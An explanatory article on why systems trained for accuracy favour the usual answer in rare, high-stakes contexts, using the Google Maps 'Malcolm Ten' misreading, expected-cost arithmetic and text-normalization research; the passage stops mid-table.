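# Predictions that are usually right but wrong in rare, high-stakes contexts

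## How can a prediction be right almost every time and still be the wrong one to make?

Developers usually build predictive systems, from navigation apps to chatbots, to be right as often as possible, so these systems tend to give the answer that fits most cases that look similar. In a few settings that answer is wrong, and the mistake can do far more harm than an ordinary one.

The standard example is a street name that Google Maps misread. On 19 November 2013 Allison Bland, a media specialist at Princeton University, wrote on Twitter that Google Maps had directed her to "turn right on Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The sociologist Benjamin (2019) recounts in *Race after Technology* that Bland was driving through Brooklyn and that the voice had read the X as a Roman numeral. The X was the surname of Malcolm X, the Black American leader. *Discriminatory data*, a review of Benjamin's book by Bonhomme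 (2020), quotes the tweet as continuing "and I knew there were no black engineers working there". Baratunde (2013), in *Google Maps Kings Malcolm X as Malcolm The 10th*, described a similar misreading in Lansing, Michigan, over Thanksgiving that month, and suspected that every street with the name was misread the same way. Two reports don't show how often the error occurred, but the suspicion is reasonable, since a fixed rule will make the same mistake each time it is applied to the same string.

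A numeral is nonetheless a sensible guess. X stands for ten, and the Government of Canada's guide to Roman numerals lists their continued use after the names of rulers and aristocrats (Charles IV, Pius XII), ships (Bluenose II) and space vehicles (Saturn V). Scotland had four kings called Malcolm, and historians write the last as Malcolm IV. A capitalised first name followed by a capital X therefore looks like a ruler's name from the spelling alone.

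The X in Malcolm X has another origin. Malcolm Little took it as a surname to mark the loss of his African ancestry. Followers of the Nation of Islam, the religious movement he had joined, commonly did the same, according to the National Park Service's *Learning from Malcolm X*. Betty Sanders, who later married him, became Betty X in 1956. So X is a surname for a whole group of people, most of them far less famous than he was.

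Speech software gets from a written street name to a spoken one through text normalization, which turns written forms such as "3 cm" or "9/11" into words to speak. *The Kestrel TTS text normalization system* (Ebden and Sproat, 2015) describes how one component of Google's speech software did this. Kestrel first splits the text into tokens, roughly the strings between spaces, and assigns them to classes, then a separate stage puts each token into words. In a design like this, if the first stage classes the X in Malcolm X as a numeral, the second can only produce some way of saying ten.

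People wrote much of this software by hand. Wu, Gorman and Sproat (2016) reported in *Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization* that this was true of every real-world speech application. A developer might write a grammar that lists the possible readings of a token and use a statistical model to pick the best one in context. "Malcolm Ten" may therefore have come from a written rule rather than from training. But tuning a rule to get the most examples right tends to favor the numeral, just as training a model to do so does. Even Benjamin, who treats the misreading as evidence of exclusion in design, calls the ability to interpret an X as "ten" a "hard-won design achievement".

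### Accuracy and expected cost

The *usual answer* is the answer that is correct in most cases that look alike on the surface. For example, the usual answer for a capital X after a first name is the number ten. A *rare context* is an uncommon setting in which the usual answer is wrong, such as a passage about a member of the Nation of Islam. An answer's *base rate* is how often it is correct across all cases, regardless of context. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that a system gets right. A program that always gives the usual answer has an accuracy equal to that answer's base rate, so it scores very well if the base rate is very high.

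Accuracy counts each mistake once, whatever its consequences. An *error cost* is the harm that one kind of mistake does, on a scale that lets people compare kinds of mistake. The unit is arbitrary, because only the ratio between costs affects which system comes out ahead. *Expected cost* combines harm with frequency. For each kind of mistake, multiply its probability by its cost, then add the products:

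expected cost = P(misread surname) × cost of a misread surname + P(misread numeral) × cost of a misread numeral

The more accurate of two rules can still do more harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a speech system meets 10,000 strings that consist of a name followed by "X". The X is a numeral in 9,990 of them and a surname in 10. One rule reads every X as a numeral and is right 99.9% of the time. A second rule looks for signs of a surname in the surrounding text. It catches all 10 surnames but also misreads 100 numerals as letters, so it is right 99.0% of the time. If misreading a surname does 500 times as much harm as misreading a numeral, the first rule does 50 times as much harm in total as the second.

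| Invented example, 10,000 strings | Always read a numeral | Look for surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Surnames misread (of 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Numerals misread (of 9,990) | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Total cost | 10 × 500 = 5,000 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Expected cost per string | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The second rule makes ten times as many mistakes as the first but does a fiftieth of the harm. The first rule also gets every surname wrong, which its score of 99.9% doesn't show.

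Real systems have this weakness. *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (Sproat and Jaitly, 2016) found that neural networks for text normalization had very good overall accuracy but still made problematic errors. Numbers above a billion, for example, seldom appear in ordinary text, and *Positional Description for Numerical Normalization* (2024) reports that models without its method read only 11% of them correctly. The method describes the position of each digit, and models using it reached 98% on a test of 1,000 random examples after training on 10,000.

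The result of the invented example does not depend on the exact figure of 500, because the second rule does less harm whenever a misread surname is more than ten times as harmful as a misread numeral. But the result can reverse if surnames are rare enough. If only one string in 100,000 held a surname, and the second rule still misread about 1% of numerals, it would cause about 1,000 units of harm to prevent 500. The first rule would then be better on both measures. So a system that makes a rare, serious mistake should not always change its answer, since avoiding the mistake can do more harm than the mistake itself.

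Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Researchers do sometimes grade mistakes by severity. *Positional Description for Numerical Normalization* labels as "fatal" an output in which a model read the house number in "6318 Military Road" as "six hundred thirty one thousand eight hundred eighteen". It labels as "critical" an output in which a lap time of 49.297 seconds became 49.277, a one-digit error that few listeners would notice. Such labels rank mistakes by severity, which accuracy does not. Calculating expected loss also requires ratios, so someone has to judge how many critical errors are as bad as one fatal error, a number that can't be found by counting strings, however many there are.

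### Rare, ambiguous and costly cases

Rarity, ambiguity and the harm an error would do are separate properties that are easy to confuse. A rare string can be perfectly clear. For example, writers use Roman numerals for years only in very formal settings, but MCMLXIV has only one reading, 1964, and a program with the rules for combining numerals will get it right however seldom it appears.

Other strings are ambiguous but common, and mistakes in reading them do little harm. CSTR's *Text analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the University of Edinburgh's Festival speech synthesizer, gives the sentence "On May 5 1985, 1985 people moved to Livingston", where "1985" is first a year and then a quantity. "Dr" can likewise mean "doctor" or "drive", and Festival chooses between them with a few tests on the neighbouring words. If nothing follows "Dr" and the word before it is capitalised, the program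 picks "drive". If a capitalised word follows and the word before is lowercase, as in "see Dr Smith", it normally picks "doctor". A driver who hears "turn left on Oak Doctor" can usually still work out the street.

A mistake can also have serious consequences when the text is common and unambiguous, as house numbers are. No reader would take 6318 for a number above six hundred thousand. The error on Military Road was a failure to read digits, and a better model can correct it without becoming more likely to miss another legitimate reading.

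An X used as a surname is a hard case because it is rare, it looks exactly like a numeral, and Bland's reaction suggests that some listeners hear the misreading as much more than a slip. A rule that treats X as a surname on limited evidence will get some numerals wrong, as the second rule did in the invented example, so the most accurate rule may not be the one that does the least expected harm.

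*Don’t Override Screen Reader Pronunciation* (Roselli, 2023) reproduces a comment by Brennan Young that gives another example, from medical products used with screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud for blind users. Young reported that some voices in the same screen reader announced "IV" as "four" and others as "roman four". Both were wrong, because "IV" in those products meant "intravenous" and users needed to hear the two letters. Young reported no injury, but a wrong word in a clinical instruction could matter more than one in the title of a film.

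Young's example also shows that a case is rare only relative to some body of text. After a ruler's name or in a chapter heading, IV means four. In a medical product, "intravenous" may well be the most common meaning, so a voice tuned to general English could misread it most of the time. The same is true of place names. Taranaki and Whangārei are rare words in English as a whole but common ones on New Zealand roads. Google Maps used to pronounce such names using generic text-to-speech rules, according to PPC Land's *Google Maps launches Maori pronunciation voice across four platforms*. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* describes how the company then built a new voice with help from Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, and with public data on place names.

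Ambiguity depends on the information that a system consults. A reader who has heard of Malcolm X, or who knows that Scotland had only four kings named Malcolm, won't read the X in "Malcolm X Boulevard" as "the Tenth". Speech systems hold some of this knowledge in pronunciation dictionaries, which Andrew Breen, then research director for text to speech at Nuance Communications, called "the first port of call" in Alabama Public Radio's *Hey Siri, What Did You Say?* (2015). An entry for Malcolm X could have corrected Bland's directions, but it wouldn't have helped with a less famous person with the same surname. Breen similarly said that without full context, nobody can guarantee the right reading of common words that are also place names, such as Mobile in Alabama.

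A navigation voice also has to say something, because a driver approaching a junction has little use for *abstention*, which means declining to answer, asking a question, or passing the case to a person. Breen said that a device that has lost its internet connection, perhaps in a tunnel, "can't just say no".

### Training sets, losses and reward models

A *training set* is the collection of examples a system learns from. CSTR's manual describes how to make a small one for a token such as "Dr". The developer finds every occurrence in a large body of text, labels each as a title or a street, and records features such as nearby punctuation and capital letters. A program then uses the labelled examples to build a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The manual notes that even 62 million words contain few tokens of particular types. For the same reason, a training set drawn from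 ordinary text is likely to contain very few X-surnames.

The *loss* is the number that training tries to make small, normally an average over all training examples. If every wrong answer has a penalty of 1, then in the invented example the rule that always reads a numeral has a loss of 0.001, and the rule that looks for surnames has a loss of 0.010, so training would select the first. The penalty of 500 for a misread surname affects this calculation only if somebody includes it in the loss.

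An *annotator* is a person who labels or compares outputs, for pay or on request. Chatbot developers ask annotators which of two or more outputs is better and collect the answers as *preference data*. They use these data to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores new outputs, and then use the scores to train the chatbot further. For instance, an annotator might hear two versions of the same directions, one with "Malcolm Ten" and one with "Malcolm X", and mark the better one. A simple record of that comparison would include the annotator's choice, but not how much worse the other version was or for whom.

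## Why does training for accuracy favour the usual answer?

A neural network is hard to train with a penalty of 1 for every wrong answer. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. A small step seldom changes which answer the network ranks highest, so the count of wrong answers usually stays the same and doesn't show which direction to step in. Developers instead have the network assign a probability to every possible answer and train it to improve those probabilities.

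The standard measure is *cross-entropy loss*. For a single example, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 nats if it was 50%, and 6.9 nats if it was 0.1%. Developers train language models with this loss, where the "answer" is the next word or piece of a word.

### A loss that rewards true probabilities

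Suppose that in some context a fraction q of the training examples read X as "ten" and the rest read it as a letter. If the model gives "ten" a probability of p, its average loss in that context is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The curve rises on both sides of that point, so the model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its true frequency. The same holds for any number of possible answers. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets out the argument for language models.

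The calculation applies to each context separately. If X is a surname in every passage about the Nation of Islam, then q is zero in those passages, and a model minimises its loss by giving "ten" a probability of zero there, however common numerals are elsewhere. So with unlimited examples and a model that can represent any pattern in them, cross-entropy doesn't favour the answer that is most common overall. Accuracy wouldn't either, because the most accurate system gives the most frequent answer in each context, which in those passages is the letter.

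Training on cross-entropy also tends to produce good *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training can still easily improve the model. But a model can be well calibrated and still miss every rare context. In the invented example of 10,000 strings, a model that gave "ten" a probability of 99.9% every time would be perfectly calibrated, since 99.9% of the strings are numerals. Its probabilities would not distinguish the numerals from the other strings, and a program that spoke the most probable answer would say "ten" every time.

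Real systems can fall short of the ideal in three ways. The input may lack the words needed to determine the right answer, the model may make too little use of those words, or the training labels may give the usual answer even when it is wrong.

### Missing information

A model can't distinguish two contexts that look identical to it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before "her" or "his" are "out of". A trigram model therefore gives "her" and "his" the same probabilities in both sentences, and if the sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

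If 999 in every 1,000 such sentences were about men, the model would minimise its loss by giving "his" a probability of 99.9%. It would seldom be wrong overall, but it would be wrong about nearly every woman. More examples wouldn't help, because the model never receives the word that would show whether the person is a man or a woman.

Modern language models take far more than two words as input, but a developer can recreate the problem by giving them too little text. A navigation app, for instance, might send its speech component only the name of a street, with no text about the person the street is named after.

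The missing information can also be a fact that training hardly covered. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound doesn't carry over directly to surnames, which are less arbitrary because the surrounding text often contains clues. But it does suggest that a model can't be relied on to learn a fact that its training data mentions only once.

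### Information that a model underuses

When the input contains the deciding words, a model can lower its loss by using them, but only slightly. In the invented example, X is a surname once in 1,000 strings. A model that ignores the surrounding text minimises its loss by giving the surname a probability of 0.1%. Each surname then adds about 6.9 nats to the total loss, almost 7,000 times as much as each numeral. Averaged over 1,000 strings, however, surnames contribute only 0.007 nats per string, and numerals contribute another 0.001. Learning to recognise every surname could therefore lower the model's average loss by at most 0.008 nats.

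A second model that gave the correct answer a probability of 99.2% on every string, whether a surname or a numeral, would have about the same average loss as the first model. But it would read all ten surnames correctly, while the first model would read none of them correctly.

The individual corrections also cancel out. In a standard network, each example pushes the score for an answer by the gap between the probability the model gave and the one it should have given. If the model gives the letter a probability of 0.001, one surname pushes towards the letter by 0.999 and 999 numerals push back by 0.001 each, so the total is zero. Only parameters that respond to the surrounding words still receive a net push, and those parameters also serve many other predictions.

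The reward is even smaller in general text. Aboulalaâ shows that the total mismatch between a model and its training data is the sum of the mismatches in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. If a context occurs once in a million predictions, a mistake with a loss of 6.9 nats adds about 0.000007 nats to the average. Developers can offset this by multiplying the loss on chosen examples, but that has its own problems.

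A small reward matters most when a model has limited capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network trained on a mixture of tasks. It defines the utility of each feature the network could learn as the frequency of the feature's task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility. A feature that helps in one example in 1,000 must therefore help 1,000 times as much in that example to match the utility of a feature that helps in every example.

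They then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. The rate of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch (the group of examples used in one training step) to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. In the small ones, updates from frequent text erased what the model had learned from one rare example before the next one appeared. Even with the same total number of examples, models did worse on a task when its examples came 100 at a time, every 100 batches, than when one came in every batch.

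Competition for a model's limited capacity can also produce a sharp threshold in what it learns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, each person accounted for less than a millionth of the training text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about them, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the mixture and reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

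Gu and colleagues compare training a model of limited size to packing a knapsack. The model lowers its average loss most by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of space, so it stores a fact only if that fact comes up often enough. In line with this, their models memorised more biographies when the researchers discarded some at random, because the remaining ones then came up more often.

These experiments suggest that larger models should have less trouble with rare contexts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found the opposite in a different setting. They trained models on pairs of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. For example, "Happy New" is followed by "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" is followed by "Day". One kind of statement was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a model gave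 the common answer to the rare statement, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct.

This error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities: how much more common the usual statement was, how long the text was compared with the words that set it apart, and how large the model was. A model is therefore more likely to miss a single deciding word in a long sentence than a deciding phrase in a short one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress text more efficiently and so tend to merge a rare pattern into a common one that resembles it.

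The two findings are compatible because the experiments posed different problems. The artificial tasks in the study by Huang and colleagues had their own format and didn't compete with a common reading of nearly the same words. "Malcolm X" and "Malcolm IV" look alike, so the overshadowing experiment is closer to the case of the misread street. But that experiment used small synthetic datasets and mostly models far smaller than today's leading ones. Neither finding justifies assuming that greater size alone will fix this kind of error or make it worse.

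Studies of how language models learn facts from ordinary text mostly find the same bias towards frequent facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through its training and found that the more often a fact appeared in the data, the more likely the model was to recall it. This link grew stronger as training went on. But the models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts mentioned ten times or fewer in their data, and forgot some mentioned more than 1,000 times.

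The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into changes in parameters, can also affect how much a model neglects rare cases, even when the data and the loss stay the same. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared two optimizers on made-up facts about people, some mentioned much more often than others. Muon did about as well as the widely used Adam on the common facts and much better on the rare ones.

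### Popularity as a shortcut

A model may have learned a fact and still answer as if it had not. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested this with questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They used ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and ten attributes, including mountain height, city population and the atomic number of elements. They asked about each pair in twelve ways, varying the wording, the order of the names, and whether they asked for the larger or the smaller. They also asked each model separately for the two values being compared.

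Ranking the pair by the model's own figures gave the right answer considerably more often than asking the model directly. The smallest models did barely better than chance on the direct question.

To find out what determined the direct answers, Lehmann and colleagues had to separate fame from size, since famous things are often large. The better-known city was the more populous one in 63% of their pairs, and the better-known country in 68%. In most of these datasets, the usual answer of picking the more famous item is therefore right more often than not. Elements are an exception, because light ones such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the most familiar. The better-known element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs.

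The researchers therefore selected a subset of questions in which each of four cues pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, and every combination of right and wrong cues appeared equally often. The cues were popularity (measured by page views), the order of the names, how closely a name is associated with words like "longest", and the model's own numbers. For each cue, they calculated how much more often a model was right when the cue pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one.

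| Cue | How many times as often models were right when the cue was right |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Largest of the surface cues, almost 2 for one small model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with size words | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Rises with model size, to about 1.5 |

Popularity has a modest effect, but it appeared in models of every size. At a ratio of 1.25, for example, a model that was right 60% of the time when the less famous entity had the higher value would be right 75% of the time when the more famous one did. The order of the names had a larger effect. Since that order is unrelated to how common an answer is, not every shortcut is a preference for the usual answer.

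Larger models followed their own numbers more, especially when those numbers were accurate. In tests on three Qwen3 models, having the model write out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and in the two larger models it made the effects of all three surface cues negligible. Some errors remained, and the model sometimes appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to fit it.

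The study looked only at outputs, so it can't show how training produced the preference for famous entities. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used OLMo, a family of language models with public training data, and counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in 7.4 trillion tokens of text. Half of these entities were among the most mentioned in their sample and half among the least. They asked two OLMo models which entity was more popular in each pair of the same type, then used the answers to rank the entities.

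| Rank correlation with mentions in the training data | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. In every column, the larger model's judgments follow the training data more closely than the smaller model's. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgments of popularity come mainly from the training data rather than from popularity in the world. The table would support this more directly if it compared the models' judgments with page views as well as with the training data. Popularity is a problem when it affects the answer to a different question, as it did with the rivers and mountains,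 but not when somebody asks for a ranking by popularity.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when language models answered factual questions with the wrong entity, that entity was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases. A wrong answer picked at random would also sometimes be more popular than the right one, so only the upper part of that range is good evidence that models favour popular entities.

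### Labels that repeat the usual answer

A model that uses all the available information can still learn the wrong reading if the training data contain it. Suppose the labeller marked seven of the ten surnames in the invented example as numerals. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the labels, so the best-fitting model would give "ten" a probability of 70% in the passages where that reading is wrong. A larger model or longer training would only bring the probability closer to 70%.

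Labelling errors are likely to collect in rare contexts, because a hurried labeller, or an older program that supplies labels automatically, is most likely to make a mistake where the usual answer looks right. In text normalization, for example, some reference labels give a date as "nine elevenths". Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data among the causes of false statements by language models, and note that later stages of training remove some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

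If the test labels come from the same process, the test won't reveal the problem. A system that read all ten surnames correctly would score three out of ten, and one that always said "ten" would score seven. Developers who chose by score would pick the worse system.

### What a test can rule out

Even when the test labels are correct, a context that makes up a thousandth of the examples can change the average score by at most a thousandth. Averages taken during training also hide rare cases. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later, but this difference doesn't show in the average loss, which falls smoothly.

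Counting serious errors separately is better, but finding none does not show that the error rate is zero. If a system makes a serious error with probability p on each example, the chance of seeing none in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, the left side is approximately −np, and the right side is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

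| Error rate to rule out | Independent examples needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 examples with no errors. If one error occurs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of examples, so the test needs about 474,000 examples.

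Many safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful outputs from AI models. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its true rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If a model's true rate were one in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts would produce no harmful outputs 73% of the time. The largest set in the review had 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

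The more people use a system, the lower its error rate has to be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make improbable events eventually certain. At one error per 100,000 requests, a service that handles a million requests a day will make about ten errors daily.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes deployment depend on the upper bound of the error rate rather than the observed rate. The process owner first sets the highest error rate they will tolerate on critical fields, and the system may handle documents automatically only if the upper bound is below that limit. A short test with no errors may therefore not be enough.

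Developers need far fewer examples if they know which context to test. Suppose X-surnames occur once in 1,000 strings. To keep misread X-surnames below one in 100,000 strings overall, a system has to misread fewer than one X-surname in 100. Testing 299 X-surnames without an error is enough to show that. A random sample would need about 1,000 times as many strings.

The examples still have to be independent and typical of real use. For a fixed rule, 299 sentences about Malcolm X Boulevard would count as little more than one trial. Developers also have to think of the context before they can collect examples of it, which is hardest for people who have never come across it.

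## What has converting text to speech shown about rare misreadings?

Text normalization is useful for studying rare errors because researchers know in advance which kinds of text cause trouble and can count the mistakes in each. These kinds, called *semiotic classes*, include dates, times, sums of money, measures, telephone numbers and fractions, and each is read aloud in its own way. The same string can belong to several classes. "4/5" may be a date, a fraction or a rating, and "123" is "one hundred twenty three" before "pages" but "one twenty three" before "King Ave."

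Most tokens need no change when text is converted to speech. In "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall and weighs 150lb", an example from Sproat and Jaitly, only "6ft" and "150lb" have to be rewritten as words. Their English test set had about 92,000 tokens, of which 74% were ordinary words and 19% were punctuation, which is normally silent. A program that left every word alone and skipped all punctuation would therefore be right about 93% of the time, even though it couldn't read prices.

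### Accurate networks with strange errors

In 2016 Sproat and Jaitly, both then at Google, tested whether neural networks could learn normalization from examples alone. Such examples are scarce because people who can read "6ft" don't need it written out as "six feet". So they ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian Wikipedia through Kestrel, Google's mostly hand-written system, and treated its output as correct. A manual check of about 1,000 examples suggested that Kestrel was wrong on about 0.1% of English tokens and 2.1% of Russian ones.

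They tried two designs. In the first, one network took the characters of a token and generated possible readings, such as "one hundred twenty three" and "one twenty three" for "123". A language model then selected the reading that best fitted the surrounding words. The second was a single network that received the token with three words on either side and produced the spoken words directly.

In early experiments with the single network, unchanged tokens made up so much of the training data that the network left too much text as it was. Sproat and Jaitly then kept only about one in ten of the unchanged and silent tokens, which worked best among the settings they tried. Discarding common examples is a crude form of reweighting, and it helped here because the common answer was so dominant.

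| English test tokens | Number | Two-part design | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 92,400 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Ordinary words | about 68,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Measures | 142 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| Money | 36 or 37 | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| Digit sequences | 37 | 24.3% | 86.5% |
| Fractions | 13 to 16 | 56.2% | 92.3% |
| Times | 8 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The smallest classes have too few examples for precise estimates, since a single misread time changes the accuracy for times by 12.5 percentage points.

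Some of the errors changed a number or its unit. The two-part design read "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros" and "60" as "six". The single network read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters", and in Russian it read "16 GB" as "sixteen hertz". Sproat and Jaitly point out that neural networks are good at grouping words that occur in similar contexts. That helps with many language tasks, but here it let the networks replace one unit with another that also follows numbers, producing fluent speech that didn't match the text.

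The amount of training data made little difference. When Sproat and Jaitly retrained the single network on 11.4 million English tokens, about 1% of the original amount, it was still 99.6% accurate and made similar kinds of errors, such as reading the date 2008-07-28 as "the eighteenth of september seven thousand two".

### Errors that a listener can't undo

In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) named the worst of these mistakes *unrecoverable errors*, which are misreadings from which a listener cannot work out what the text said. Reading "45 km" as "forty five kilometer" is ungrammatical, but the distance is still clear. A listener who hears "thirty five kilometers" instead gets the wrong distance and has no reason to doubt it. These errors are sporadic, so nobody knows when the next one will occur.

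In some unrecoverable errors, a network clearly gives the usual answer in a rare context. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues note that a network might read "April 12, 908" as "April twelfth, nineteen o eight", even if it reads three-digit numbers correctly elsewhere. They estimate that perhaps 99% of dates in this form on Wikipedia have a four-digit year, so a network learns to read a four-digit year there.

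Other errors occur because a network has failed to learn how digits map to number names. For example, it may read "60" as "six", which is wrong in any context. These errors still tend to occur where training examples are scarce, such as in long numbers and unusual units, but a system can avoid them without understanding the context.

### Forbidding impossible readings

A program can rule out "euros" as a reading of "£" without using the rest of the sentence. Sproat and Jaitly did this with a *finite-state transducer*, a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow matches a piece of the input and produces a piece of the output, so each complete path gives one permitted reading. Their grammar for money and measures had about 150 lines. It also used lists of about 450 such expressions and a component for number names learned from a few hundred examples.

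Suppose the token is "200 kg". The transducer matches it and returns two permitted readings, "two hundred kilogram" and "two hundred kilograms". The network then builds its answer one word at a time. After "two hundred", the filter gives "milligram" an infinite penalty, so the network can't output it, however high its probability. The network can still output "kilogram" or "kilograms", and a large bonus for completing a permitted reading makes it less likely to stop at "two hundred". If the transducer doesn't match a token, the network runs without the filter.

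The filter raised accuracy on English measures from 97.2% to 99.3% and on money from 97.2% to 100%. Those gains come from only three measures and one sum of money, so Sproat and Jaitly also tested sentences with many such expressions. Accuracy on 979 measures rose from 97.9% to 99.1%. The filter corrected "33 rpm", for example, which the network alone had read as "thirty two revolutions per minute".

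In Russian, the filter lowered the accuracy score for measures from 87.7% to 85.6%, mainly because some reference labels were wrong. In 34 of the 50 cases that scored worse with the filter, Kestrel had wrongly labeled a well-formed measure as silence. In nearly all the others, Kestrel had corrected a grammatical mistake in the Wikipedia text, while the filter had kept the mistake. The filter was a clear improvement in another 67 cases.

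Zhang, Sproat and colleagues extended the idea to *covering grammars*, which list the reasonable readings of a token without choosing between them. These are much simpler than Kestrel's grammars, which must produce the one right reading in context, and a program can learn most of a covering grammar from data. For number names, the program needs the meanings of the basic words and about 300 longer examples. The words in the French "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" (97) mean 4, 20, 10 and 7. The program finds that 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 gives 97, and builds a general grammar from many such results.

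The program handles dates similarly. It extracts a pattern of month, "the", ordinal number and year from "Jan 4, 1999", read as "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine". The same pattern covers "March the fifth twenty twelve". The researchers kept only patterns that occurred at least 50 times, to remove accidental ones.

A program that applies a grammar to a trained network has to calculate the probabilities before it removes the words the grammar forbids. Suppose the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each. It then gives a probability of 0.5 to stopping after "one two three" and 0.9 to stopping after "one twenty three". The complete readings have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "one twenty three" is more likely. But if the program removes the forbidden words first and then rescales what remains to add up to 1, stopping becomes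 certain in both cases and the readings tie.

The largest gains came on a new test of about a million tokens per language, which Google had prepared for a public competition. Measures were especially hard in the English test because Kestrel had started to treat phrases such as "5 kilograms" as one token, a form that was rare in the network's training data. The covering grammar raised accuracy on measures from 73.3% to 88.5%. The following table counts errors only among English tokens that the network read differently with and without the grammar.

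| Class | Errors by the network alone | Errors with the covering grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 453 | 75 |
| Counting numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |

With the grammar added, only one of the 75 remaining errors on measures was unrecoverable: "4 kg" read as "four grams". Many of the others were slips such as "forty five minute", where the network alone had said "forty five millimeters". Yet overall accuracy rose only from 99.17% to 99.22%, which on its own would have given almost no reason to add the grammar.

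On another test, which human annotators had corrected, the network with its grammar made 1,536 real errors in 540,000 tokens. The researchers estimated that Kestrel made about 3,600. But the network still read the Roman numeral II as "the third" and, in one case, the word "but" as "Sunday", and Kestrel never makes errors of that sort.

### Readings that are possible but wrong

A covering grammar rules out only the readings a token can never have. X can stand for "ten", so a covering grammar that handles Roman numerals would permit both "Malcolm Ten" and "Malcolm X", and another method is needed to choose between them.

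Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg (2022), in *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization*, used a language model called BERT to choose between possible readings of a sentence. Their grammar first lists the readings. BERT then scores each one by hiding its words in turn and measuring how well the rest of the sentence predicts them, and the program picks the reading with the best score. The researchers compared this hybrid with a rule-based system that ignores context and with a neural network called Duplex. They used a general test and 231 sentences that they had collected because the right reading depends on context.

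| Test | Rules alone | Duplex | Grammar and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7,551 sentences | 97.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
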